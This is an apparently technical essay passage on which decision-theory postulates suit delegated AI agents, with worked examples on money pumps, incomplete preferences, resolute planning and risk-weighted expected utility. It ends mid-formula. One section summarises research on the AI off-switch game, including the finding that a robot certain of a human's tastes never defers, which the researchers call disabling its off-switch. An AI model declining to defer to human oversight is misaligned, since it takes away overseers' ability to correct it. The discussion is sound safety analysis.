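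A designer can violate transitivity without noticing. Suppose a user tells a booking agent to get the more comfortable ticket if the prices are about the same, and otherwise the cheaper one. The designer interprets "about the same" as less than €10 apart. An airline then offers three fares on one flight: Basic for €300, Plus for €308 with extra legroom, and Flex for €316 with extra legroom and an empty seat alongside. The agent prefers Plus to Basic and Flex to Plus, because each upgrade costs only €8. But it prefers Basic to Flex, because they are €16 apart, so its preferences form a cycle.

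If an agent ranks options for a group by majority vote, the result can be a cycle even if each member's own ranking is transitive, as Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose Ana ranks the fares Basic, Flex, Plus from best to worst, Ben ranks them Flex, Plus, Basic, and Cara ranks them Plus, Basic, Flex. Two of the three prefer Basic to Flex, two prefer Flex to Plus, and two prefer Plus to Basic.

### The money pump

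*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a professor with cyclic preferences over three contracts. The professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The booking agent can lose money in the same way. Suppose it holds a Basic ticket, and a reseller will exchange any fare for another at the price difference plus a €1 fee.

| Swap | Agent pays | Why the rule accepts | Total spent |
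|---|---|---|---|
| Basic for Plus | €9 | More comfort for less than €10 | €309 |
| Plus for Flex | €9 | More comfort for less than €10 | €318 |
| Flex for Basic | −€15 (a refund) | Saves €10 or more | €303 |

The agent is back where it started, €3 poorer, and the reseller can begin again.

This pump works only if the agent trades myopically, judging each swap as if no other would follow. The agent must also be willing to pay at least a little for a fare it prefers, and its preferences must not change along the way. Finally, the reseller must know the cycle to make the offers in the right order. This last condition is easier to meet with software than with a person, because anyone who can query a public booking agent can learn its preferences by trying combinations of fares. People also tend to notice that they are losing money, and Gustafsson cites evidence that they don't let others pump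 them indefinitely, whereas a program detects the losses only if somebody has written a check for them.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and using that prediction to make its earlier choices. It predicts that it would swap Flex for Basic at the end. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with Basic for a total of €303, while refusing would leave it with Plus for €309. The difference is less than €10, so it keeps the more comfortable Plus. It has paid one fee and holds a fare it prefers to its original one. Gustafsson accepts this reply and therefore considers the standard pump unconvincing.

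Foresight does not protect the agent against every pump. In one version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the payment comes first. With the fares, the reseller would begin by offering to go away for €1. If the agent refuses, the reseller will offer Flex, and if the agent refuses that too, Plus, each for the difference in price. The agent again reasons backwards. If offered Plus, it would take it over Basic. When offered Flex, it would therefore be choosing between Flex and Plus, and would take Flex. The agent prefers Basic at €301, which it gets by paying the €1, to Flex at €316, which it would end up with by refusing. So it pays €1 for a ticket it could have kept for free. In effect, it pays to stop itself from making the later choices. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays over $1,000,000.

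The agent could refuse all trades, or only those that complete a pump. Gustafsson objects that when the agent is offered Plus, it prefers Plus to Basic, and its earlier plan to refuse doesn't alone give it a reason to do so. This objection matters less to a designer, who can program the refusal anyway, than to someone who wants to show that cyclic preferences are rational. But an agent that never trades will miss useful exchanges, and one that only blocks pumps still can't identify the best fare for its user.

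The stronger reason for a designer to want transitivity is that without it, a website's sorting order can decide which ticket the user gets, even if no hostile reseller is involved. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences among three tickets and goes through the list, keeping the winner of each comparison. It buys Flex if the order is Basic, Plus, Flex, but Plus if the order is Flex, Basic, Plus, and Basic if the order is Plus, Flex, Basic.

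To make the agent's preferences transitive, the designer has to depart somewhat from what the user said. The designer could replace the €10 threshold with prices for comfort, say €12 for the legroom and €5 for the empty seat, which would make Plus the best of the three. The agent would then refuse to pay €8 more for Flex, although the user's instruction favoured Flex over Plus. The user would also have to supply the two prices, which is harder than saying "about the same".

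Ties can violate transitivity too. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Software has a similar problem when it rounds. An agent that cares only about price, but treats any difference below €10 as a tie, may switch from a €300 ticket to a €308 one and then to a €316 one, which it considers worse than the first. Designers can avoid this by rounding only the prices they display and letting the agent compare exact prices.

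### No preference and indifference

A user may violate completeness by having no view about how two very different options compare. Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a free weekend, choosing between a visit to an old friend and a music festival. The user doesn't prefer either. If the two were equally good to the user, adding a €20 voucher to the visit would settle the choice. But the user may still be unable to choose, because €20 is trivial compared with the differences between the two weekends.

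Philosophers say a person has a preferential gap between two options when they prefer neither and a slight improvement to one may not change that. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts a choice between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An extra dollar settles the first choice, because the person was indifferent between the pots, but it may not settle the second. An agent that has seen a user choose each of two options half the time can't tell whether the user is indifferent or has a preferential gap. To find out, it has to improve one option slightly and see whether the user then chooses that option every time.

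Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and object that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, similarly criticize AI systems that represent a person's values with a single utility function, since some of those values may have no common measure.

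Completeness is nevertheless convenient, because the agent always has an answer and a single utility function can represent its preferences. The agent needs only a procedure for comparing options as they come up, not a stored list of every comparison. Gustafsson likens it to a calculator, which works out each sum when asked. A designer can easily write such a procedure, but it has to put friendship and music on one scale. If the user has no view about how they compare, the designer has to invent one, and the agent will apply it to every later choice of the same kind.

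Without completeness, the agent can use several utility functions at once. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The agent prefers the visit with the €20 voucher (A-plus) to the visit alone (A), but has no preference between the festival (B) and either of them. It starts with A-plus. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer A-plus to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the visit but without the voucher.

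Nothing forces the agent to accept either swap, so the trader can't count on a profit. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer pump. The agent again starts with A-plus, and it knows that it will receive these offers in order, with any acceptance ending the sequence:

1. the visit with a €10 voucher
2. the visit with no voucher
3. the festival with a €20 voucher
4. the festival with no voucher

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A-plus. It has no preference at the fourth offer, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the bare festival, which is worse than the festival with a voucher, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the festival with a voucher. A cautious agent accepts the third offer. Its choice at the second offer is then between the bare visit and the festival with a voucher, and again it might choose either. So refusing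 the first offer could leave it with the bare visit, which is worse than the visit with €10, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the visit with €10. It accepts the first offer and loses €10 for nothing.

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, an agent that has given up A-plus for B will refuse A. The rule also blocks the longer pump. Once the agent has refused the visit with €10, it can't take the bare visit, and once it has refused the festival with a voucher, it can't take the bare festival. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A-plus or to the festival with a voucher. Neither is worse than the visit with €10, and A-plus is better, so the same caution now leads the agent to refuse the first offer.

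Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson considers a related policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to deviate. He objects that the better festival ticket is no longer available at the last step, so taking the worse one is not irrational. He may be right about what rationality requires, but a designer only needs a rule that prevents the loss and does no harm, and Thornley's rule does both under these three conditions.

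The assumption about coming offers is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Suppose the agent gives up A-plus for B and the festival is then cancelled, leaving only the bare visit or a weekend at home. The rule forbids both because they are worse than A-plus, so the designer has to add an exception for surprises. The agent must also remember what it has turned down. If it loses that record between sessions, a trader can pump it by waiting for the next session.

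### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

At the start, the agent would have taken either A or B. After it gives up A-plus for B, the rule makes it refuse A, so it behaves as if it preferred B to A.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studies an agent with incomplete preferences that compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another available one, and picks freely among the rest. He proves that this agent avoids sure losses, including in many cases where it is uncertain about what will happen. He also argues that if the agent knows from the start which choices may come up, the gaps in its preferences remain, because it was free to pick any of the remaining plans. New options it had never considered can close some gaps. Even then, if the options fall into groups that are comparable only within themselves, such as visits and festivals,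 the agent will be free to choose between the best of each group.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the moment when the agent picks a plan, since from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that such preferences would not predict what the agent does next time. If it chose B over A-plus today, it might choose A-plus when offered the same options tomorrow.

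How long an agent remembers its past choices affects whether gaps in its preferences continue to show in its behaviour. A weekend planner that starts afresh each month will still have pairs of options it does not rank. An agent that runs for years on a single memory will accumulate options it must refuse, so its behaviour will look more and more complete. The designer can clear the memory after each task, but a trader can then spread a money pump over several tasks.

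Deliberately completing an agent's preferences may also bring gains. In Wentworth and Lorell (2023), *Why Not Subagents*, two friends share a pizza and each can veto any swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance that each will give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the two probabilities so that they can expect as much anchovy as before, the only effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit to more complete ones.

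This is a good argument for settling trade-offs in advance when an agent serves a family or a company, but it is weaker when the agent has one user. The two friends refuse every swap that either of them dislikes, whereas Petersen's agent may take either option when it has no preference, and can plan to accept anchovy as a step towards getting pepperoni. The agreement also depends on both friends expecting the same offers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, oddly, the friends in their model look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

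Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause trouble when there is risk. Suppose the agent keeps two utility functions for the weekend, one that mostly values company and one that mostly values music. The visit scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, the festival scores 0 and 10, and a local concert with a neighbour scores 4 on both. Tossing a coin between the visit and the festival has an expected score of 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to the concert. Yet it prefers neither the visit nor the festival to the concert. This violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance, which says that if one lottery is better than another, some outcome of the first must be better than some outcome of the second. He proves that the principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over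 a rich enough range of options. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences. A designer who drops completeness should at least expect some odd choices between gambles.

### Asking the user

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for giving AI systems utility functions because preferences that aren't complete and transitive don't support choosing a most preferred outcome. The weekend planner has no most preferred outcome, but it can still act by picking any option that no other option beats or by asking the user.

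Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, work out when asking is best. Their model has two players, a human and a robot, and both want the human's utility to be as high as possible. The game goes like this:

1. Chance determines the human's tastes and the random errors in the human's choices. The robot can see neither.
2. The human sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter.
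3. The robot estimates the human's tastes from the list. It then carries out a new option, does nothing, or defers to the human.
4. If the robot defers, the human either lets it carry out the new option or switches it off, which keeps things as they were.

The results depend on whether the robot is certain of the human's tastes and whether the human makes errors.

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
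|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Human makes errors | Deferring is never best | Deferring is sometimes best |

The last case is the realistic one, and a simple example shows what it depends on. Suppose a booking agent is considering changing a ticket. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Making the change is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks and the user always answers correctly, the change goes ahead only when it helps, which is worth 6. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

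0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. If the agent were 95% sure that the change would help, asking would be best only if the user erred less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should ask if the user is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

Asking also takes the user's time. If each question carries a penalty of 1 in the example, the user's error rate has to be below 30% for asking to be worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any such penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's tastes will never defer, even to a human who makes no errors.

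They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions even though they differed in accuracy. A designer therefore gains more from representing uncertainty at all than from representing it precisely. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that doesn't defer as disabling its off-switch. That description is strong, because the model covers only permission for one proposed action, and a robot could act without asking and still shut down when told to.

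In this game, the robot asks because it doesn't know what the human prefers, but in a preferential gap the human has no preference to report. Benavoli and colleagues model one form of this, in which the human can't distinguish between options of nearly equal value. If the robot already knows the options are that close, deferring is worse than acting, since the human can't tell it anything useful and the model includes a penalty for an imprecise answer.

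Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and so appear irrational to an agent. Suppose the user picks the visit six times out of ten and the festival four times. An agent that assumes complete preferences may conclude that the user slightly prefers the visit and errs 40% of the time. If it applies that error rate to all the user's answers, it will also stop asking about tickets, where those answers are reliable. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on such forced choices, in which people must say which of two responses is better. Designers can avoid this problem by letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and by using a model of preferences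 that can represent this answer.

It can still make sense to ask a user who has no preference. The question may prompt them to form one, and people may reasonably want to make certain choices themselves. But the agent should then present the choice as the user's to make, and should not treat the answer as evidence of a preference they already had.

Uncertainty alone is a weak basis for keeping an agent under control, because the agent will defer less as it learns more about an error-prone user. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. This means giving up the continuity postulate, which rules out infinite differences in value.

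### When to keep each postulate

An agent that acts for someone should almost always have transitive strict preferences. The main exception is an agent built to forecast a person's choices, which should reproduce any cycles in them. A group that insists on majority voting may also produce cycles, and its agent then needs a published tie-breaking procedure so that the order of the options doesn't decide the result. If a designer drops completeness, they can replace transitivity with a weaker condition that forbids any cycle containing a strict preference. Petersen shows that this condition is enough to prevent traders from forcing a loss on the agent.

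Completeness is worth keeping when the options differ mainly in things the user already trades off, such as price and travel time, and when the agent makes many small decisions or has nobody to ask. It is also worth keeping when a designer wants to use money pumps to justify the other postulates, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence both assume it.

A designer has reason to drop completeness when the options differ in kind, the stakes are high enough to justify interrupting the user, and the user has time to answer. The agent then needs a record of the options it has turned down and a default for when the user doesn't reply. For the free weekend, it could make a refundable booking for the visit and let the user decide by Thursday.

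## Choosing postulates about risk and planning ahead

An agent that plans ahead has to rank options it may never reach. Independence requires that ranking to match the one the agent would give if it reached those options, so a designer who drops independence also has to decide whether the agent will keep to its plans.

### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a user asks an agent to pursue a claim against a builder. There is a 75% chance that the court will dismiss the claim at a first stage, leaving the user with nothing. If the claim survives, the builder will offer €3,000 to settle. The agent can accept or go to a full hearing, which has an 80% chance of winning €4,000 and a 20% chance of winning nothing.

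At the start, planning to settle gives a 25% chance of €3,000, and planning a hearing gives a 20% chance of €4,000. These are the options from the common ratio effect, so an agent that copies the usual human preferences will rank settling and the hearing differently at the two moments. The values below come from the earlier prospect-theory calculation.

| When the agent compares them | Settle | Go to a hearing |
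|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 334 | 386 |
| After the claim survives | 1,148 | 898 |

The agent plans to go to a hearing if the claim survives, but settles when it does. The claim's survival doesn't justify the change, because the plan was already made for that case. An agent that satisfies independence would make the same choice when planning and after the claim survives.

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes an example Howard Raiffa used in 1968 to argue for independence. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. A white ball gives a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether a choice announced at 8:55, before the draw, should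 differ from one made at 9:05, after a white ball has come up. Someone who answers no to both accepts independence for this case. But people usually want the certain $1 million if an orange ball also pays $1 million, and the gamble if an orange ball pays nothing.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A naive agent reapplies its decision rule at each point to the options that remain. In the builder case, it plans a hearing and may pay €200 for an expert report that only a hearing would need. It never goes to the hearing, so the money is wasted whatever the court does. *On The Independence Axiom* describes how a trader can also exploit such an agent. Suppose the agent holds a signed agreement to settle, and a broker charges €10 to replace it with a commitment to a hearing and €10 to change it back. The agent pays once before the first stage. If the claim survives, it pays again, so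 it has spent €20 to return to its original agreement.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around it. It foresees that it would settle, so it does not count the hearing as a plan it could carry out. Then a law firm offers to take over the claim under a contract that commits everyone to a hearing and gives the firm €500 of any award. The agent compares settling, a 25% chance of €3,000 that it values at 334, with the contract, a 20% chance of €3,500 that it values at 343. It signs, accepting the fee to stop itself from settling later, and would accept any fee up to about €605. With the €500 fee, the user gets €700 on average, less than the €750 from settling or the €800 from going to a hearing without the firm.

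A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. It goes to the hearing, pays nobody, and gets the 20% chance of €4,000 that it preferred. But there is a 5% chance overall that the claim survives, the agent turns down a certain €3,000, and the user ends up with nothing. A user with the same preferences as the agent would have wanted to accept the €3,000 when it was offered.

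The naive agent is the easiest to program, since it calls the same function for every choice. The sophisticated agent needs the whole tree and has to work backwards from its last choices. The resolute agent also needs the tree, plus a stored plan and a way to tell when the plan is out of date.

### Where independence comes from

Lotito sets out three conditions on planning that together imply independence:

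- **Reduction:** the agent judges a plan only by the outcomes it can lead to and their probabilities, however many stages it has.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent does what it planned unless it learns something new.
- **Separability:** at each point the agent chooses as it would if the decision began there, ignoring branches it can no longer reach.

If the agent prefers €3,000 to the hearing when that is the whole decision, separability implies that it settles if the claim survives. Dynamic consistency then implies that it planned to settle, and reduction implies that it prefers a 25% chance of €3,000 to a 20% chance of €4,000. The same argument works for other amounts and probabilities, and when the user gets something after a dismissal, so it proves independence in general.

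The economist Peter Hammond published the best-known version in 1988. He derived independence and a complete, transitive ranking from the principle that acts are valued only by their consequences throughout a decision tree. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* later split that principle into the three conditions. The name "consequentialism" causes some confusion because Hammond uses it for the whole principle, while the economist Mark Machina uses it for separability alone.

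An agent that reverses its ranking in the builder case must violate at least one of the conditions, and each type of agent violates a different one.

| Agent | Reduction | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |
| Sophisticated | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Resolute | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |

The sophisticated agent violates reduction because it rejects the hearing when it has to choose in stages, but would choose the same odds and prizes if it could commit to them in one step.

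A designer has little reason to drop dynamic consistency, since an agent without it wastes money on plans it will not carry out. If the designer drops reduction, whoever arranges the stages can change the agent's choice without changing any odds or prizes. People seem to violate reduction. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky described this same tree and asked people to commit themselves before the first stage. Most chose the 3,000, although most people choose the 4,000 when the odds come in a single step. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment on trees of this kind, in which violations of reduction and of dynamic consistency depended heavily on the size of the probabilities. A designer therefore can't assume that a user is consistently naive, sophisticated or resolute.

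That leaves separability, which has respectable critics. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk someone has borne still matters to them after it has passed. On this view, the agent at the courthouse door should still compare a 25% chance of €3,000 with a 20% chance of €4,000, because it ran the risk of dismissal to get there. Edward McClennen took much the same position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the fullest defence of resolute choice. Hill (2020) goes further, arguing that theorists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version doesn't conflict with rules that violate independence.

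### Why software can keep a plan

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, and his objection to refusing trades that one prefers also applies to refusing the settlement. He has two further objections. If the agent has changed its preferences to match the plan, its original preferences were at fault, since it had to abandon them to avoid a loss. If adopting the plan somehow removes the ability to deviate, the agent has used an option that was not in the original tree, and someone could charge for that option, as the law firm does.

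These are good objections to resolute choice as an account of human rationality. However firmly a person resolves to refuse €3,000, they can still accept it. But with a few lines of code, a programmer can make an agent store "go to the hearing" and never reconsider it. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) argues both that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser and that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute.

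*On The Independence Axiom* draws the same practical lesson and compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could replace without contradiction. It argues that an agent's protection from money pumps comes from keeping to its plans, whether or not it satisfies independence. This is right about resolute agents, but the paper also counts sophisticated agents as safe, and the law firm's fee is a counterexample.

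One difficulty with keeping a plan is handling news. Suppose a witness withdraws and the chance of winning the hearing falls from 80% to 50%. A resolute agent should revise its plan by recalculating from the start of the tree with the new probability. It then compares a 25% chance of €3,000, worth 334, with a 12.5% chance of €4,000, worth 307, and settles. If the agent treated the claim's survival as the same kind of news, it would be a naive agent again.

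The designer also has to choose where the tree starts. The agent goes to a hearing if the user hires it before the first stage, but settles if the user hires it the day after the claim survives, even though the user's tastes, the odds and the money are the same. An expected-utility agent gives the same answer on both days. This dependence on the starting point seems a more serious problem for a delegated agent than Gustafsson's objections, because users will start using the software at arbitrary moments.

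Planning also takes more computation without independence. Suppose an agent faces five yes-or-no choices in a row, with a coin toss between consecutive choices. An expected-utility agent can work backwards and settle each of the 341 decision points in the tree separately, because the best overall plan always contains the best choice at every later point. Without independence, this shortcut can miss the best plan. A resolute agent may then have to compare whole plans. Each plan specifies a choice for each of 31 possible histories of tosses, so there are 2³¹ plans, or about two billion.

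Finally, the user may intervene. If the agent asks for approval before it refuses €3,000, a user with ordinary preferences will tell it to settle, and the agent will end up acting as a naive agent would. A designer who wants a resolute agent has to ask the user at the start whether they want the plan kept, and decide what happens if the user later changes their mind. For most consumer products, the user should be able to overrule the plan, but this loses much of the advantage of resoluteness.

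### Risk-weighted expected utility

A designer can also drop independence if the user cares about something that expected utility leaves out. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) argues that expected utility does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum, and proposes risk-weighted expected utility as an alternative.

To build it, rewrite expected utility in steps, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) does. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, up to uₙ. The agent is sure of at least u₁. It gains the step from u₁ to u₂ with probability P₂, the chance of getting the second outcome or better, and so on up the list. Buchak then passes each of these probabilities through a function r:

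REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the agent gives less weight to improvements it might not get, and so is more cautious. The mathematics resembles the 1992 version of prospect theory, but the interpretation differs because Buchak's agent knows the odds, and r describes how much it cares about the better outcomes compared with the worse ones. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes the same idea in terms of the weight on each outcome, which depends on that outcome's probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

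Suppose r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and utility is the number of euros. Since p² is the chance of succeeding in both of two independent tries, this rule values a gamble halfway between its average result and the average of the worse of two tries. For the hearing, these averages are €3,200 and €2,560, so the hearing is worth €2,880.

| When the agent compares them | Settle | Go to a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 469 | 480 |
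| After the claim survives | 3,000 | 2,880 |

The rule reproduces the usual human reversal without a curved utility function. It leads to the same conflict between plan and action, so the designer still has to choose between a sophisticated and a resolute agent.

The agent's choices depend on the shape of r. With r(p) = p², it prefers to settle at both moments, by 187.5 to 160 and by 3,000 to 2,560, because dividing every winning probability by four divides both values by sixteen. This agent still violates independence with Raiffa's urn if $5 million is worth twice as much to the user as $1 million. The sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.990 when orange pays a million, but the preference reverses when orange pays nothing, because the values are then 0.012 and 0.020. A designer who wants to match a particular user's choices has to fit r to that user, because giving up independence isn't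 enough to produce the right pattern.

The main objection to the new formula is that it is unnecessary. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way is to describe the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down €3,000 may be worse than just ending up with nothing. If its utility is −1,500, the hearing is worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 2,900, which is less than 3,000, so the agent settles. In a one-step choice between a 25% chance of €3,000 and a 20% chance of €4,000, the agent doesn't turn down a certain sum, so it takes the €4,000 gamble, which is worth 800 against 750. Before the first stage of the claim, planning a hearing is worth 800 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 725, against 750 for settling. The agent plans to settle and does settle, which is also what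 most people committed to in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

Buchak rejects this kind of redescription, as a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* explains. For a designer, the most important objection is that with unlimited redescription, the postulates rule nothing out. If a programmer may add any context to an outcome and give it any utility, every set of choices maximizes expected utility and no test could catch a mistake. Attaching a gamble's minimum to a single outcome also looks artificial, because the minimum is a fact about the whole gamble.

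A designer can often settle this by asking the user. Someone who says "I would never forgive myself for refusing the money" is describing an outcome, and the agent should count the regret as part of it. Someone who says "I want to be sure of getting something" is describing the gamble, which r captures better. Clatterbuck and colleagues also prefer to model caution separately from utility. The same r applies to every new gamble, whereas the designer would have to assign a new number to regret for each situation in which the user might feel it.

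### Absolute priorities and tiny probabilities

An agent with an absolute priority violates continuity. A designer might want such a priority in a travel agent that should "never risk a life to save money". The agent would compare tickets by the chance of a fatal accident and compare prices only if those chances were equal.

The fatal risks of two tickets are never equal. Suppose, for illustration, that one ticket costs €300 and carries a fatal risk of 20 in 100 million, and another costs €3,000 with a risk of 19 in 100 million. The agent buys the second, paying €2,700 to remove a risk of one in 100 million, or €270 billion for each death avoided. It would also pay €27,000 for the same reduction. Since nobody can estimate such risks to the nearest one in 100 million, errors in the estimates would in practice determine which ticket the agent buys, regardless of price.

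A very large finite weight works better. If the agent values avoiding a death at €10 million, the difference in risk between the tickets is worth 10 cents, so it buys the cheaper one. It would still pay up to €10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. This rule satisfies continuity, though some users will dislike putting a price on a life.

Another repair is to treat any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. This works for a single trip but fails when the agent books many. If each of a million trips carried a 0.9 in a million risk of death, the agent would count them all as safe. Yet the expected number of deaths would be 0.9, and if the risks were independent, there would be about a 59% chance of at least one death. The designer would need to apply the limit to the combined risk of all the agent's bookings.

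Violating continuity does not expose an agent to a sure loss. Gustafsson shows that a trader can charge such an agent a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances, but he calls this argument only "almost" a money pump. He also accepts that an infinite difference in value might justify paying. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, derives a rule that compares options on one level of importance before moving to the next. This rule violates continuity but satisfies independence, so an agent with absolute priorities can be dynamically consistent.

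Absolute priorities work best when they apply to what the agent does, since the agent can know that for certain. Benavoli and colleagues propose such a priority for shutdown instructions, and suggest that a developer's standing instructions to a language model could outrank a user's requests in the same way. An agent that must obey any shutdown instruction it receives can do other work until one arrives, but an agent told to minimize the probability of missing one would have the travel agent's problem, and might spend all its time checking its microphone.

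### When a delegated agent should satisfy independence

Independence suits an agent that makes long plans, because the agent can find the best plan by working backwards and then has no reason to abandon it. It also suits an agent whose user may take over or start using it partway through a decision, because its advice doesn't depend on where the decision began. If an agent trades with strangers, independence prevents them from profiting by splitting an offer into stages. Independence also suits an agent that makes many small choices, because it has less reason to be cautious about each one.

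The case is weaker for a large decision that the user faces only once, such as how to take a pension. Someone may reasonably give up a higher average for a guaranteed minimum, and may want the agent to do so even if this violates independence. How an agent should treat unknown odds is also disputed. Many people prefer bets with known probabilities, but Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that under general conditions this preference too leaves an agent open to a money pump.

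Concern for fairness can conflict with independence. In an example of Machina's that Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Independence forbids this preference because it implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either. *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency* argues that people who care about chances in this way need not be dynamically inconsistent.

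A family's booking agent could face the same choice with one free upgrade. When the coin lands on Abigail, a naive agent prefers another toss to giving her the seat, so it tosses again and never stops. A resolute agent gives her the seat. Gustafsson's solution is to treat "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because the agent picked her" as different outcomes, so the agent doesn't violate independence. Both the resolute approach and Gustafsson's require the agent to remember that it has already tossed the coin.

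## Building a decision rule, including when the odds are unknown

An agent needs a decision rule as well as a list of postulates to rank two options. Expected utility requires numerical probabilities and utilities, which the agent may not have. Chu and Halpern's generalized expected utility (GEU) can also use verbal grades and sets of probabilities. It keeps the form of expected utility but lets the designer replace the numbers, the multiplication and the addition.

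### The components of a rule

GEU represents beliefs with a plausibility measure, Pl. It gives every set of states a value from a plausibility domain, a partially ordered set with a lowest value ⊥ and a highest value ⊤. The measure must give ⊥ to the empty set and ⊤ to the set of all states, and adding states to a set must never lower its plausibility. Probabilities meet these conditions, and so can the words "impossible", "unlikely", "likely" and "certain". Unlike two probabilities, two plausibilities may be incomparable.

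A utility function represents tastes by assigning each consequence a value from a utility domain. The domain can be any set with a relation "at least as good as", provided that every value is at least as good as itself. Chu and Halpern don't require the relation to be transitive, because people's preferences sometimes aren't.

"Unlikely" times "terrible" has no ready-made meaning, so the designer has to supply one. The operation ⊗ takes a plausibility and a utility and returns a valuation. The operation ⊕ combines two valuations into one, and a relation ≲ compares valuations. The three sets of values and the two operations make up an expectation domain, which must meet four requirements:

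- E1: (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).
- E2: x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x.
- E3: ⊤ ⊗ u = u.
- E4: every utility is also a valuation, and utilities compare with each other in the same way in both roles.

Because of E1 and E2, the order in which a program lists the outcomes can't change the result. E3 and E4 make an outcome that is sure to happen worth exactly its utility, so the agent ranks such outcomes by their utility.

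Suppose an act yields utility u₁ in the set of states X₁, u₂ in X₂, and so on up to uₙ in Xₙ. Its generalized expected utility is

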